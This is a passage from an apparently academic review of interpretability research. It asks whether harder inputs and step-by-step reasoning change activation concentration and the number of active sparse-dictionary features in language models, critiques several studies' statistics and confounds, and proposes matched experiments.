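In the most detailed study of graded problems, *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave language models easier and harder versions of several tasks and found that harder inputs lead to sparser activation vectors at the final layer. This appears to contradict the hypothesis that harder inputs activate more dictionary features. AdaptiveK is designed on the opposite assumption and gives more features to more complex texts. But the study measured sparsity in the raw coordinates of the activation vector, before any dictionary was applied, which is different from counting active dictionary features.

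### Measures of concentration

Jin and colleagues study the last hidden state, the activation vector at the final layer for the final token of the prompt. Its coordinates are almost never exactly zero, so counting the non-zero ones would give about the same number for every input. They measure concentration instead, meaning how much of the vector's squared size lies in its few largest coordinates. Their main measure is Top-k Energy:

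Top-k Energy = sum of squares of the largest k% of coordinates / sum of squares of all coordinates

The largest coordinates are those with the largest absolute values. Two other measures use all the coordinates. For a vector h with d coordinates,

Hoyer sparsity = (√d − L1/L2) / (√d − 1)

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / d, where pᵢ = hᵢ² / Σ hⱼ²

Here L1 is the sum of the coordinates' absolute values and L2 is the activation norm. Hoyer sparsity is 0 if all coordinates have the same size and 1 if only one is non-zero. Effective rank falls as the activation gets sparser, from 1 if all coordinates have the same size to 1/d if only one is non-zero.

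The vectors (7, 5, 5, 1) and (9, 3, 3, 1) both have length 10 and four non-zero coordinates. With k = 25, Top-k Energy uses only the largest coordinate, which gives 49/100 for the first vector and 81/100 for the second.

| Measure | (7, 5, 5, 1) | (9, 3, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero coordinates | 4 | 4 |
| Top-25% Energy | 49% | 81% |
| Hoyer sparsity | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Effective rank | 0.74 | 0.48 |

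Doubling every coordinate of the vector leaves all three measures of concentration unchanged, so differences in activation norm, which can badly distort feature counts, can't produce the result through rescaling alone. Jin and colleagues also report the average absolute coordinate, which does depend on the vector's scale.

A vector with no structure provides a baseline for these measures. If a long vector's coordinates are drawn at random from a normal distribution, the top 5% by magnitude hold about 28% of the squared norm, the top 10% hold about 44%, and the effective rank is about 0.48.

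### Graded mathematics problems

In most of the experiments, the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Jin and colleagues chose this setting because written reasoning made the pattern less stable.

Jin and colleagues' first test uses MATH-500, which has 500 MATH problems in five difficulty levels. In Qwen2.5-7B, concentration rose with each level, and its correlation with difficulty was above 0.89 in absolute value for Top-10% Energy, Hoyer sparsity and effective rank. They call the effect noisy on individual examples and clear only across a dataset, so this figure almost certainly describes the averages of the five levels rather than the 500 individual problems.

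A correlation across level averages can be much higher than the correlation across individual problems. Suppose the five levels have average Top-10% Energies of 50.0%, 50.1%, 50.2%, 50.3% and 50.4%, while individual problems vary around their level's average with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The correlation is 1 across the level averages but only about 0.14 across problems. With just five points, a correlation must exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, so 0.89 is barely significant.

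The same applies to the correlation of −0.915 between Top-10% Energy and accuracy on MATH-500. It compares accuracy across difficulty levels, whereas a single answer is either right or wrong.

The second dataset, DeepMath-103K, gives a better idea of the effect on single problems. Its difficulty scores run from about 1 to 10. Jin and colleagues sampled 10,000 problems for Qwen2.5-7B and report p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁹ for all the measures. With that many problems, a p-value of this size corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.23, so difficulty accounts for about 5% of the variance in concentration. If both quantities are roughly normal, the harder of two randomly chosen problems has the more concentrated vector about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if difficulty and concentration were unrelated.

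The correlations for two smaller models are similar:

| Model and layer | Top-5% Energy | Top-10% Energy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, last layer | 0.129 | 0.130 | −0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, last layer | 0.271 | 0.271 | −0.135 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 8 | −0.072 | −0.089 | 0.052 |

The link between difficulty and more concentrated vectors at the last layer is real, since chance would hardly ever produce correlations like these across thousands of problems. But it is too weak to predict how difficult any one problem is. At layer 8 all the correlations have the opposite sign, so harder problems have slightly less concentrated vectors.

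### More answer choices, conflicting context and longer context

The other three tests keep the question the same and change what surrounds it, so they avoid some of the usual differences between easy and hard mathematics problems.

| Test | What changes | Models | Result for the harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer choices | 10, 15 or 20 options | Qwen2.5-3B and four others | more concentrated at each step, in nearly all 14 subjects |
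| Conflicting context | the context contradicts what the model learned in training | Qwen2.5-3B, and models with 32 and 70 billion parameters | more concentrated, with shifts of 0.010 to 0.038 in Qwen2.5-3B |
| Longer context | background text of about 8,000 to 64,000 tokens | Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-7B | more concentrated, but only in the final layers |

For the first test, Jin and colleagues took questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with ten options per question. They added wrong options by changing existing ones, such as by flipping a sign or altering a unit. Not every added option makes a question harder. One sample question asks for the greatest negative number in a set, and one of its new options is 125, which is easy to rule out because it is positive.

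The conflict test pairs each question with a true statement or an altered one. For example, the context might say correctly that an equation shows the equality of two expressions, or wrongly that it shows the equality of 9. The shift in Qwen2.5-3B was small but very consistent across questions, with p-values below 2 × 10⁻²⁹.

These tests come close to the situation the hypothesis describes, because a model has more rival answers to represent when it is given twenty options or a context that contradicts its knowledge. Concentration rose in both tests. If each coordinate stood for one concept, concentration should have fallen, because more coordinates would be large.

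### Training on a synthetic knowledge graph

To find out where the pattern comes from, Jin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial knowledge graph. A knowledge graph is a collection of facts that each link two entities through a relation, such as "Ann is the mother of Beth". Rules produce new facts from existing ones:

r₃(x, z) ⇐ r₁(x, y) and r₂(y, z)

For example, if x is the mother of y and y is the mother of z, then x is a grandmother of z. The artificial graph uses meaningless symbols, so a fact might read "Q5 P2 Q9". The model learns to predict the last symbol from the first two.

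The easy test set contains facts from the training data. The medium and hard sets contain facts that are absent from the training data but follow from the rules. Surprisingly, the medium set requires rules with at least three steps, while the hard set requires rules with only one or two. Jin and colleagues explain that short rules are easy to satisfy, so a question often has several valid answers, and the model has to choose between them. Long rules usually leave few possible answers, often just one.

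| Layers | Training steps | Accuracy: easy, medium, hard | Top-5% Energy: easy, medium, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,500 | 64%, 42%, 31% | 26.11%, 26.03%, 26.26% |
| 16 | 2,500 | 81%, 58%, 37% | 27.64%, 27.58%, 27.76% |
| 32 | 1,500 | 78%, 57%, 37% | 30.28%, 30.54%, 30.84% |
| 32 | 2,500 | 81%, 63%, 38% | 29.60%, 29.75%, 30.11% |

Only the largest model shows a steady rise in concentration from easy to hard, which leads Jin and colleagues to conclude that the pattern appears once a model has enough capacity and training. Even there, the differences are tiny. In the third row, accuracy falls by 41 percentage points while Top-5% Energy rises by 0.56. In the smaller models, the hard set also has the highest concentration, but by less than 0.2 points. Because the differences are so small, showing that model size explains the pattern would require repeating the training with other random seeds.

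The hard set also separates difficulty from required computation, because its facts take fewer steps to derive than those in the medium set. Yet the largest model's vectors are more concentrated on the hard set. Concentration here follows the error rate, and perhaps the number of plausible answers, but not the number of steps.

### The familiarity explanation

Jin and colleagues also followed the largest model through 5,000 training steps, using a fixed set of training facts. Top-5% Energy rose from about 27.5% at the start to nearly 32% after about 1,300 steps, then fell to 27.8%. Accuracy climbed from about 10% to over 60% while Top-5% Energy rose, and stayed near 75% while it fell.

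They interpret this as the result of two phases of training. The model first picks out a few useful features, which concentrates its activation vectors. As it masters its training data, it spreads the information over more coordinates. The model doesn't get enough training on unfamiliar inputs to complete the second phase, so their vectors remain concentrated. On this account, hard problems produce concentrated vectors because few like them appeared in training.

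This explanation is reasonable, but the training curve supports it only weakly. The model's vectors were just as spread out before training, when no input was familiar, as they were at the end. Both values are close to the 28% expected for random numbers. A better test would vary how often each fact appears in training and check whether the more frequent facts have more spread-out vectors.

The mathematical argument for the two phases has problems of its own. It concerns N, the average absolute coordinate over the training set, with a small adjustment that makes it smooth. Its rate of change is

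dN/dt = −D − C + R

D is the effect of the training loss, C is the effect of weight decay (a penalty that shrinks a model's weights), and R is a remainder. Early in training, C is the main influence and N falls. Later, if some examples remain hard and the loss pushes their large coordinates outward, D becomes negative enough for N to rise.

The experiment used no weight decay, so C would be zero and the explanation for the first phase wouldn't apply. N also depends on the length of the vectors, so it can fall without concentration rising. In the second phase, the persistently hard examples make N rise, whereas under the familiarity account the well-learned examples would have to become less concentrated. The theorem may be correct for its simplified model, but it explains little about why hard inputs differ from easy ones.

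### Choosing worked examples by concentration

Jin and colleagues turned their finding into a method for choosing the worked examples that go into a prompt, called Sparsity-Guided Curriculum In-Context Learning. It assumes that examples help most if they are about as difficult as the new question:

1. Compute the Top-k Energy of every candidate example and sort the examples into groups from low to high.
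2. For a new question, find the examples closest to it in meaning.
3. Compute the question's own Top-k Energy and keep the close examples from the same group.

With this method, Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.60% of MATH-500, compared with 75.20% for Auto-CoT, which chooses varied examples by clustering. The difference of 1.4 percentage points is seven problems out of 500 and could easily be chance, since each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points.

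A real improvement would still not show that concentration measures difficulty, because it could come from the requirement that examples be similar in meaning to the question. Choosing groups at random in the third step would show whether matching by concentration adds anything. MATH problems come with difficulty levels, so a researcher could also match examples by level and see whether that works better than matching by concentration.

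### Output confidence

The model normalises its last hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix to score every possible next token, so the shape of this vector is directly linked to the prediction. A model that has to answer at once is likely to be confident about an easy problem and unsure about a hard one. The concentration of the last hidden state could therefore reflect uncertainty about the next token and have no further connection to the problem's difficulty.

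Several of the results fit this explanation. Adding plausible options or a contradictory statement should make a model less certain, and the hard questions in the knowledge graph are hard because they have several valid answers. The effect is clearest at the last layer, which is closest to the output, and weak or reversed at layer 8. If the effect came from solving the problem, it should probably also appear in the middle layers, where much of that work takes place.

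The last layer may also be a poor guide to the rest of the model. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) estimated how well a sparse sum of directions describes the activation vectors at each layer, and found that the vectors appear sparsest in the first and final layers.

Jin and colleagues do not control for the entropy of the model's prediction. This would be fairly easy, because the run that produces the last hidden state also produces the next-token probabilities. If hard problems still had more concentrated vectors than easy ones with the same entropy, uncertainty about the next token couldn't fully explain the difference.

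### A few outlier coordinates

A few coordinates that are large on nearly every input can also raise concentration. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studied these outlier dimensions at the last layer of many language models and found that they push the model towards predicting frequent tokens. The other coordinates can together outweigh this push when a different token fits the context.

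This suggests that the pattern may arise because, when a model can't work out an answer, the coordinates that would favour a specific token are smaller while the outliers stay much the same. Suppose a vector has 100 coordinates, one of which is 10, while the squares of the other 99 add up to 100. The largest coordinate then accounts for 50% of the vector's squared size. If the others all shrink by 20%, their squares add up to 64, and the largest coordinate's share rises to 100/164, or 61%. The other 99 are no more concentrated than before, because their relative sizes haven't changed.

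Outliers probably matter in the Qwen models. In one test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top 5% of coordinates held between 57% and 76% of the squared norm, at least twice the share expected for random numbers. The average absolute coordinate in this model also fell as DeepMath problems got harder, with a correlation of −0.384, the strongest of any measure. This could happen if most coordinates shrank while a few stayed large, or if the whole vector became shorter.

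Jin and colleagues don't report concentration without the outliers. Recomputing Top-k Energy with the same few coordinates left out for every input would test this explanation directly.

### Prompt length

Harder inputs are also longer in several of the tests. Extra answer options add text, and the long-context test deliberately varies length from about 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. As a result, neither the answer-option test nor the long-context test can separate the effect of difficulty from that of length.

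The conflict test is better in this respect, because replacing "two" with "9" hardly changes the length. A further experiment even points the other way. Jin and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B questions such as what colour mangoes are on the inside, each after one of four kinds of context:

| Context | Example | Top-5% Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | 57.2% |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | 58.2% |
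| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | 59.8% |
| Random | Promotion | 76.0% |

The random context is a single word, so its prompts are the shortest, yet their vectors are by far the most concentrated. Length alone therefore can't explain the whole pattern.

But these results also fit poorly with the claim about difficulty. Adding the word "Promotion" raises concentration by 19 points over a related context, while a false statement raises it by less than 3. One stray word probably doesn't make a question about mangoes so much harder. Jin and colleagues say the random context is furthest from the model's training data, which may be right, but an unusual prompt isn't necessarily a difficult one. Any effect of the final token being close to the start of the prompt would also be largest in the random context.

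The effective ranks reported for this experiment should be ignored. They lie between 0.60 and 0.68, but under the definition above, a vector with 57% of its squared size in 5% of its coordinates can't have an effective rank above 0.35.

### From coordinates to dictionary features

Even if harder tasks do make the last hidden state more concentrated, the number of active dictionary features could rise, fall or stay the same. A dictionary's directions usually combine many coordinates. Take a dictionary with four directions, all of length one and at right angles:

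(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½)

Here the more concentrated vector has more active features. The vector (5, 5, 5, 5) has the lowest possible concentration and only one active feature, because it is 10 times the first direction. The vector (10, 0, 0, 0) has the highest possible concentration and four active features, because it is 5 times the sum of all four directions.

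The harder-is-sparser finding is therefore not evidence against the hypothesis. It would be more relevant if Jin and colleagues had measured how concentrated the strengths of dictionary features are. Even then, whether the count rose or fell would depend on the sparsity setting, because spreading the same content over more directions can first raise the count and then lower it.

Tests on other parts of a model do not show activity consistently rising or falling with difficulty either. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) examined how much activity can be removed from the feed-forward blocks of four Gemma models before performance suffers. Tasks with higher accuracy tended to tolerate more removal, which suggests that easier tasks depend on less activity, as the hypothesis would predict, but the study found no clear trend. The tasks it compared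 also differ in much more than difficulty.

### Feature counts with a graded rate of typing errors

The closest test with SAE features uses typos to make inputs progressively harder. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model on simple, typo-free children's stories, then changed one character in a growing share of the words. They used ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty so that the number of active features could vary.

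The number of distinct features active across a text rose almost steadily with the share of misspelled words. When every word contained an error, the layer-6 SAE had nearly 30% more active features than it did on the clean text. The number of active features at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B also rose as Suresh and colleagues added errors to the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Errors in 5% of the words lowered the model's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%.

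Feature counts rose as performance fell, although the results on concentration might lead a reader to expect the opposite. Both studies describe their harder inputs as further from the training data. The four-direction dictionary shows that both results can be true, since they measure different things. The results also come from different layers and tasks.

The rise in features supports the hypothesis only weakly. Suresh and colleagues count distinct features over a whole text, and this number can grow even if the number per token stays the same. If two tokens each activate three features, the total is three if the features are the same and six if there is no overlap. Misspelled words contain unusual character sequences, so they should activate a greater variety of features.

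In Llama, an error can also split a word into more tokens, which gives features more chances to be active. The small GPT-2 model avoids this problem because it reads one character at a time and the errors don't change the text's length. But a misspelled question doesn't require a longer calculation than the correct version. Suresh and colleagues regard most of the extra features as spurious, representing things that are not in the text, so the higher count may reflect confusion rather than extra work.

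*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) applies SAEs to mathematics problems at three levels of difficulty, though mainly to compare answers with and without written reasoning. Apart from that, no published study seems to have measured how the number of active SAE or transcoder features per token changes with graded difficulty while controlling for activation norm and output entropy. DeepMath-103K would suit such a study. A researcher could run a model on 10,000 of its problems, count the active features at the final prompt token in several layers with a JumpReLU dictionary, and record the norm and entropy for each problem. The researcher should then correlate feature count with difficulty across individual problems, because averaging within a few difficulty levels can make even a very weak link look strong.

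## Step-by-step reasoning compared with direct answers

Many language models can answer a question immediately or write out their reasoning first. Reasoning first takes more computation on the same problem, because every extra token requires another pass through the whole model. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* that Llama-3.1-8B wrote an average of 17 tokens per grade-school mathematics problem when asked only for the answer, and 234 when asked to reason step by step.

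Adding up active features over the whole output would mostly measure its length. At 50 features per token, the short answer would have 850 and the long one 11,700. Comparing counts per token is more useful, but the hypothesis makes no clear prediction about them. A model that writes out its steps needs to do only a little at each token, as in the coin example, but a model that answers directly has to do all the steps while processing the prompt and in one last pass. The direct answer could therefore have the higher count per token.

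### Thinking and no-thinking modes

In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which normally writes a long chain of reasoning before its solution. In no-thinking mode, they left the space for this reasoning empty, so the model went straight to the solution. The problems came from three levels of mathematics competition. For each mode, they selected the 20 features with the largest total strength over many tokens and compared their strengths:

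| Across the 20 selected features | Thinking | No-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Mean strength | about 9.0 | about 11.7 |
| Maximum | about 75 | about 60 |
| Standard deviation | about 19.0 | about 17.5 |

Cheng and colleagues describe thinking mode as "sparse" and no-thinking mode as "diffuse", but the number of active features per token can't differ between the modes, because both SAEs are TopK. That number falls from 200 to 20 early in SAE training and stays at 20 in both modes and at every difficulty level. The 20 features in the table were selected separately, and most of them may be inactive on any given token.

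The statistics show how unevenly strength is divided among the selected features. Two features with strengths of 75 and 53 and eighteen with strengths of about 2.9 would reproduce the statistics in the thinking column. For 20 strengths with mean m and standard deviation s, the effective number of features, (L1/L2)², equals 20m²/(m² + s²). This is 3.7 for thinking mode and 6.2 for no-thinking mode.

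This difference could come from the dictionaries, since each mode has its own SAE. One was trained on 108 million tokens of text with reasoning and the other on 65 million tokens without it. Their batch sizes and numbers of passes through the data also differed. Suppose the activation vectors in both modes contain the same component of length 75. One SAE might have a feature that points exactly along it, with strength 75. The other might represent it with two features at 45 degrees to either side, each with strength 53. The maximum would then be lower and the total higher, as in the no-thinking column, even though the component is the same. This is a realistic possibility because even SAEs trained on the same data often learn different features. Encoding both modes with one SAE would rule out this explanation.

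The text also differs between the modes. On the easy problems, mathematical symbols made up 22.3% of the tokens that activated the selected features in no-thinking mode and 15.6% in thinking mode. Words such as "therefore" made up 2.9% in no-thinking mode and 6.1% in thinking mode. Many SAE features respond to particular tokens, so a change in vocabulary alone could change the profile of strengths.

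No-thinking mode isn't really direct answering either. The 65 million tokens came from about 103,000 problems, an average of roughly 630 each, which is enough for a written solution. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) also found long no-think outputs in Qwen3-8B. On MATH-500, they averaged about 1,000 tokens, compared with 4,400 in thinking mode, and on the harder AIME 2024 competition they averaged nearly 4,700. Comparing the two modes therefore means comparing longer written reasoning with shorter written reasoning.

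### Stability across difficulty levels

In thinking mode, the strongest feature, number 4416, had a strength of 75.2 on easy problems, 72.8 on medium ones and 73.9 on hard ones. In no-thinking mode, the strongest feature had a strength of 60.5 on easy problems and 59.5 on hard ones. Harder problems did not make the dominant features stronger, which is evidence against a simple link between difficulty and peak strength. But ranking features by total strength favours those that are active on a large share of tokens. Such a feature may be stable because it responds to something all the texts share, such as being mathematics in English.

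Cheng and colleagues also argue that no-thinking mode adapts to difficulty. At each difficulty level, they took the 100 tokens with the highest feature strengths and recorded which feature was responsible for each. The top feature accounted for 37% of these tokens on easy problems, 83% on medium ones and 100% on hard ones. In thinking mode, the shares were 82%, 96% and 100%.

The size of the problem sets could explain this trend. The easy set has 40 problems and the medium set has 60, while the hard set, OlympiadBench, has 8,476. If the experiment included all of them, the top 100 tokens on the hard set are far more extreme than those on the other sets. Suppose two features both have an average strength of 60, with standard deviations of 10 and 8. The more variable feature supplies about 70% of the top 100 strengths among 1,000 tokens, and 98% among a million. Sampling the same number of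 tokens from each level would remove this effect.

### Suppressing the strongest features

Cheng and colleagues tested whether thinking mode depends on its strongest features by weakening three of them, one at a time, while the model wrote its reasoning. They multiplied each feature's strength by 1 − α, with α ranging from 0.1 to 1, where 1 removes the feature completely.

| Suppressed feature | Phrases like "wait", per 1,000 tokens | LaTeX formulas, per 1,000 tokens | Outputs that kept a boxed answer | Output length |
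|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28634 | +34.2 | −40.3 | 0% | +454% |
| 4416 | −19.4 | −35.2 | 10% | +410% |
| 8893 | −4.3 | −29.5 | 0% | +107% |

The model clearly depends on something that these features carry, but it may not be specific to reasoning, because all three interventions also damaged the formatting of the mathematics. Removing a feature with a strength of 75 also changes the activation vector a lot, and an equally large change in another direction might do similar damage. Cheng and colleagues report no control that tests this. They also found less varied vocabulary after suppression, but they measured variety as the number of different words divided by the length of the text, a ratio that tends to fall as a text gets longer.

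The experiment provides causal evidence, which the strength profile does not, but it doesn't connect the number of active features to the amount of reasoning. The longest outputs were repetitive and contained little information, so the model could do several times as many passes without making progress.

### Neurons per feature in the Pythia study

*How does Chain of Thought Think?* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) reports that, on the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, step-by-step prompting makes activity sparser in Pythia-70M and especially in Pythia-2.8B. The step-by-step prompt had three worked examples before the question, and the plain prompt had only the question.

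Their sparsity results use two measures other than the active feature count. The first is the share of coordinates in the activation vector that are close to zero, before any dictionary is applied. The second is the number of "activated neurons per SAE feature" at various thresholds, where a neuron is a coordinate of the activation vector. The most natural reading is that they count the large coordinates in each feature's direction, which is a property of the dictionary rather than the input.

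In the toy dictionary from the first section, token A has one active feature, with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), which involves two neurons. Token B has three active features, which involve one neuron each. A is sparser in features per token, but B is sparser in neurons per feature. Because the two counts can disagree in this way, the Pythia result doesn't show whether step-by-step prompting raises or lowers the active feature count.

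Chen and colleagues also took their measurements before the model had written any reasoning, recording the vector at the last token of the prompt in layer 2 of 32. At that point, the two conditions differ in the length and format of the prompt, and possibly in the last token, because the version with examples puts "A:" after the question.

Chen and colleagues also copied feature strengths from the step-by-step condition into the plain one. In the larger model, copying only two features raised the log probability of the correct answer by more than 2.5, while in the smaller model copying usually lowered it. Randomly chosen features often worked better than those that differed most between conditions. They conclude that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. There may be a simpler explanation, because they trained a separate SAE for each condition. If each vector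 was encoded with the SAE for its own condition, feature 17 in one code has no particular relation to feature 17 in the other, so choosing features by their difference would be little better than choosing at random.

### Features that respond to the wording of reasoning

A researcher could count only the features linked to reasoning instead of all active features. Researchers usually find these features by comparing how strongly each one activates on written reasoning and on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues took the 100 features with the largest difference and tested whether they respond to reasoning or to words that often occur in it. Their theorem on concentrated and spread-out content gives a reason to suspect that the features respond to the words.

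For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary 64-token passages, for example three single tokens at the beginning. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and kept the one with the largest effect, measured in standard deviations of the feature's strength.

Ma and colleagues summarise their result by saying that 45% to 90% of features respond to the inserted tokens, across 22 combinations of model, layer, dataset and ranking method. That range fits the 14 main combinations, but the other eight widen it to between 43% and 96%. These figures include weak effects of 0.2 standard deviations. If only effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations count, the range is 23% to 66% in the main combinations and below 10% in the Gemma 2 models. How much these features depend on single tokens therefore varies a lot between models.

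The effect on feature strength can be large even where relatively few features respond. For layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B on mathematical reasoning, where only 45% of the features responded, inserting a few well-chosen words raised their average strength from 416 on ordinary text to 550, close to the 558 found on real reasoning. Each feature had its own best insertion, so no single passage reached this level for all 100 features at once.

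The remaining features, which responded little to inserted tokens, went through a harder test. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed what each feature detects and wrote two kinds of text:

1. Text without reasoning that should activate the feature. It counted as a success if the feature reached half of its maximum strength on reasoning.
2. A paraphrase of reasoning that had strongly activated the feature. It counted as a success if the strength fell below 5% of that maximum.

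One feature in Gemma-3-4B was strongly active on a first-person explanation of how to subtract 4 stickers from 7. It was almost inactive on a version of the same solution that begins "Solving the sticker problem requires basic arithmetic". But it was strongly active on a passage about someone who "comprehensively" filtered a colony's water supply and then "thoroughly" inspected the tanks. The feature seems to detect a style of first-person report.

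None of the 248 features tested in the main combinations or the 126 tested in the others met Ma and colleagues' criteria for a reasoning feature. The test is strict because Gemini could make up to 50 attempts of each kind and needed only three successes, so a feature that usually follows reasoning could fail. However, three quarters of the searches for which the paper gives figures ended within two rounds, or ten attempts of each kind, so counterexamples were usually easy to find.

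A count of supposed reasoning features would therefore fall if someone rewrote a solution in plainer words, even if they kept every step. The total number of active features is less sensitive to rewording, because features for the new wording can replace those for the old. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses the total number of active transcoder features as one of many inputs for detecting faulty reasoning steps. The paraphrase tests don't measure this total, and they test models reading finished text rather than solving problems themselves.

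### A feature that starts written reasoning

The experiment by He and colleagues avoids several of these problems. They used the same questions and the same SAE for both kinds of prompt, and compared feature strengths at the first step of the output, before the model had written any reasoning. They then selected the features whose average strength differed most between the two prompts and tested them by raising their strength under the direct prompt.

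In Llama-3.1-8B, raising one feature at that first step increased accuracy on GSM8K from 24.5% to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% from a step-by-step prompt. The average output grew from 17 to 83 tokens. The feature seems to trigger the model to write out its steps, and those steps probably account for most of the improvement.

This is a problem for the idea that the count measures computation. If a token has 100 active features and one more switches on, the count rises by 1%, yet the model does about five times as many passes. The count might even be lower for the step-by-step prompt if the direct prompt activates other features that the step-by-step prompt doesn't. He et al. don't report counts, but their Gemma experiments used Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, in which the count can vary. Their data would be enough to compare the counts for the two prompts.

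Their results also partly answer Ma and colleagues. One control prompt told Llama to restate the problem using words such as "First" and "Therefore" but not to calculate anything. The feature was less active than under the direct prompt, so it doesn't simply respond to such words, though it may be responding to the instruction not to calculate. Other prompts, including one that told the model to "solve carefully", activated the feature at least as strongly as the step-by-step prompt, without producing higher accuracy.

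For Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues instead suppressed 25 features under a step-by-step prompt. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, while the average output grew from 421 to 479 tokens. Like the DeepSeek model, Qwen3-4B kept producing long written reasoning after it had stopped being useful. Suppressing 25 equally strong features chosen at random would show how much of the accuracy loss is specific to the selected ones.

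### A matched comparison

A fair test needs one dictionary for all inputs, with a design that lets the count vary. It should compare the same token at the same position, and the number of steps that depend on each other should be known. Chains of assignments would meet these conditions:

| Prompt | Links from d to a number | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| a = 7, e = 2, b = e, c = b, d = a, f = c, d = | 1 | 7 |
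| a = 7, e = 2, b = a, c = b, d = c, f = e, d = | 3 | 7 |

Both prompts contain the same symbols and have the same length, ending and answer, and they differ only in the order of four letters on the right-hand sides. To find d, the model has to follow one link in the first prompt, from d to a, and three in the second, from d to c to b to a. Both prompts include a second number, 2, so that the model can't succeed by copying the only number in the prompt.

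A researcher could generate thousands of such pairs with new letters and numbers and count the active features at the final "=". Longer chains will probably leave the model less certain, so the researcher should compare pairs whose two prompts have similar output entropy, and also record the activation norm and reconstruction error. If the three-link prompts still had more active features in several dictionaries, that would be good evidence for the hypothesis.

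The same task could be used to compare written with silent reasoning. The final "d =" would follow either the worked chain from d back to 7 or the same symbols in an order that doesn't help. If the count of active features reflects how much the model still has to work out, it should be lower after the worked chain, even if the model wrote that chain itself and so did more computation in total.

### Silent reasoning with a known number of steps

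No published study seems to have run this comparison with feature counts. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, come closest in task design. They used short family stories that require a model to combine 2 to 10 relations, such as "Gregory is Stella's son". Each story ends at the same kind of token, and the answer is a single word such as "grandson", so the model can't write out steps.

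They measured depth by reading the model's best guess after each layer. In some larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, the correct answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. After full training on the task, GPT-2 and Pythia models also needed more layers for longer chains.

This partly contradicts earlier work. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that later operations in an arithmetic problem use deeper layers than earlier ones. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found no significant difference in depth between models trained for long written reasoning and the models they were trained from, or between easy and hard benchmarks. Curth and colleagues suggest that the second study missed the effect because it averaged over many answer tokens and had less control over difficulty.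 A comparison of feature counts could miss a real difference for the same reasons.

Their stories aren't perfectly matched either, because longer chains make the texts longer. The number of relations also isn't always the number of steps, since adding a brother to a chain usually leaves the answer unchanged. The trained models combined relations while still processing the story. In the assignment task, a model could work out the value of each letter as it appears and only look up d at the end. The count at the final token would then be the same for one link and three, so the researcher should also count features at the earlier tokens.

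Even a count at every token could miss reasoning steps if it covers only one layer. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) trained models on questions with a known number of lookups and found that they retrieved the intermediate answers layer by layer. If such a model holds only one new intermediate answer at each layer, a longer chain would involve more layers while the count at each layer stayed flat. Only a sum of transcoder features over all layers could then show that the chain was longer.

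Models trained on ordinary text may not work in such an orderly way. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) decoded entities from the activation vectors of Llama 3 on questions that need up to four lookups. At the last token of the four-lookup questions, the final answer was readable from about layer 4 on average, but the first intermediate answer only from about layer 19. The answers don't appear in the order a person would need them, and some features for the intermediate answers may be active without contributing to the final answer.

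Some newer models reason over several steps by feeding activation vectors back into themselves instead of writing words. The model in *Beyond Dense States* (2026) uses a TopK transcoder for each step, which keeps the same number of features active whatever the problem.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested another such model, CODI, on calculations of known length. CODI has six silent steps, and for calculations with two or three steps, it formed the intermediate results in them. The chain of intermediate results did not get longer for longer calculations, even at 31 steps. The silent steps carried information mainly about the later inputs, and the last input took a separate route to the answer. A count of features at the silent steps would therefore miss part of the calculation, even if each intermediate result had exactly one feature.

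## Counting only the features an answer depends on

A feature can be active without affecting the answer, for example because it represents the genre of the text or a name that no later layer uses. Counting only the features that the answer depends on should therefore give a better estimate of the computation an input requires. But researchers identify these features in several ways, and the resulting counts can differ 25-fold for a single prediction.

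### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a map of which active features influenced which others, and the output, on one input. *Circuit Tracing* builds such graphs with its cross-layer transcoder. Graphs with a separate transcoder for each layer work in much the same way:

1. Run the input through the model and record where each attention head attends and how much each normalisation step rescales each vector.
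2. Replace the feed-forward blocks with transcoders and keep the recorded attention and rescaling fixed. Everything between one feature and the next is now linear, so each feature adds a definite amount to the weighted sum of every later feature it reaches.
3. Start from the scores of the most likely next tokens and trace these amounts backwards. A feature's influence includes its direct effect on the output and its effects through other features.
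4. Rank the features by influence and keep the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total, such as 80%.

Suppose ten features are active when a model completes "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". The table gives the size of each feature's contribution to the output and to feature 3, as a share of all contributions.

| Feature | Share of the output | Share of feature 3 | Influence |
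|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rome | 0% | 60% | 0.48 |
| 2. Capital of a country | 0% | 30% | 0.24 |
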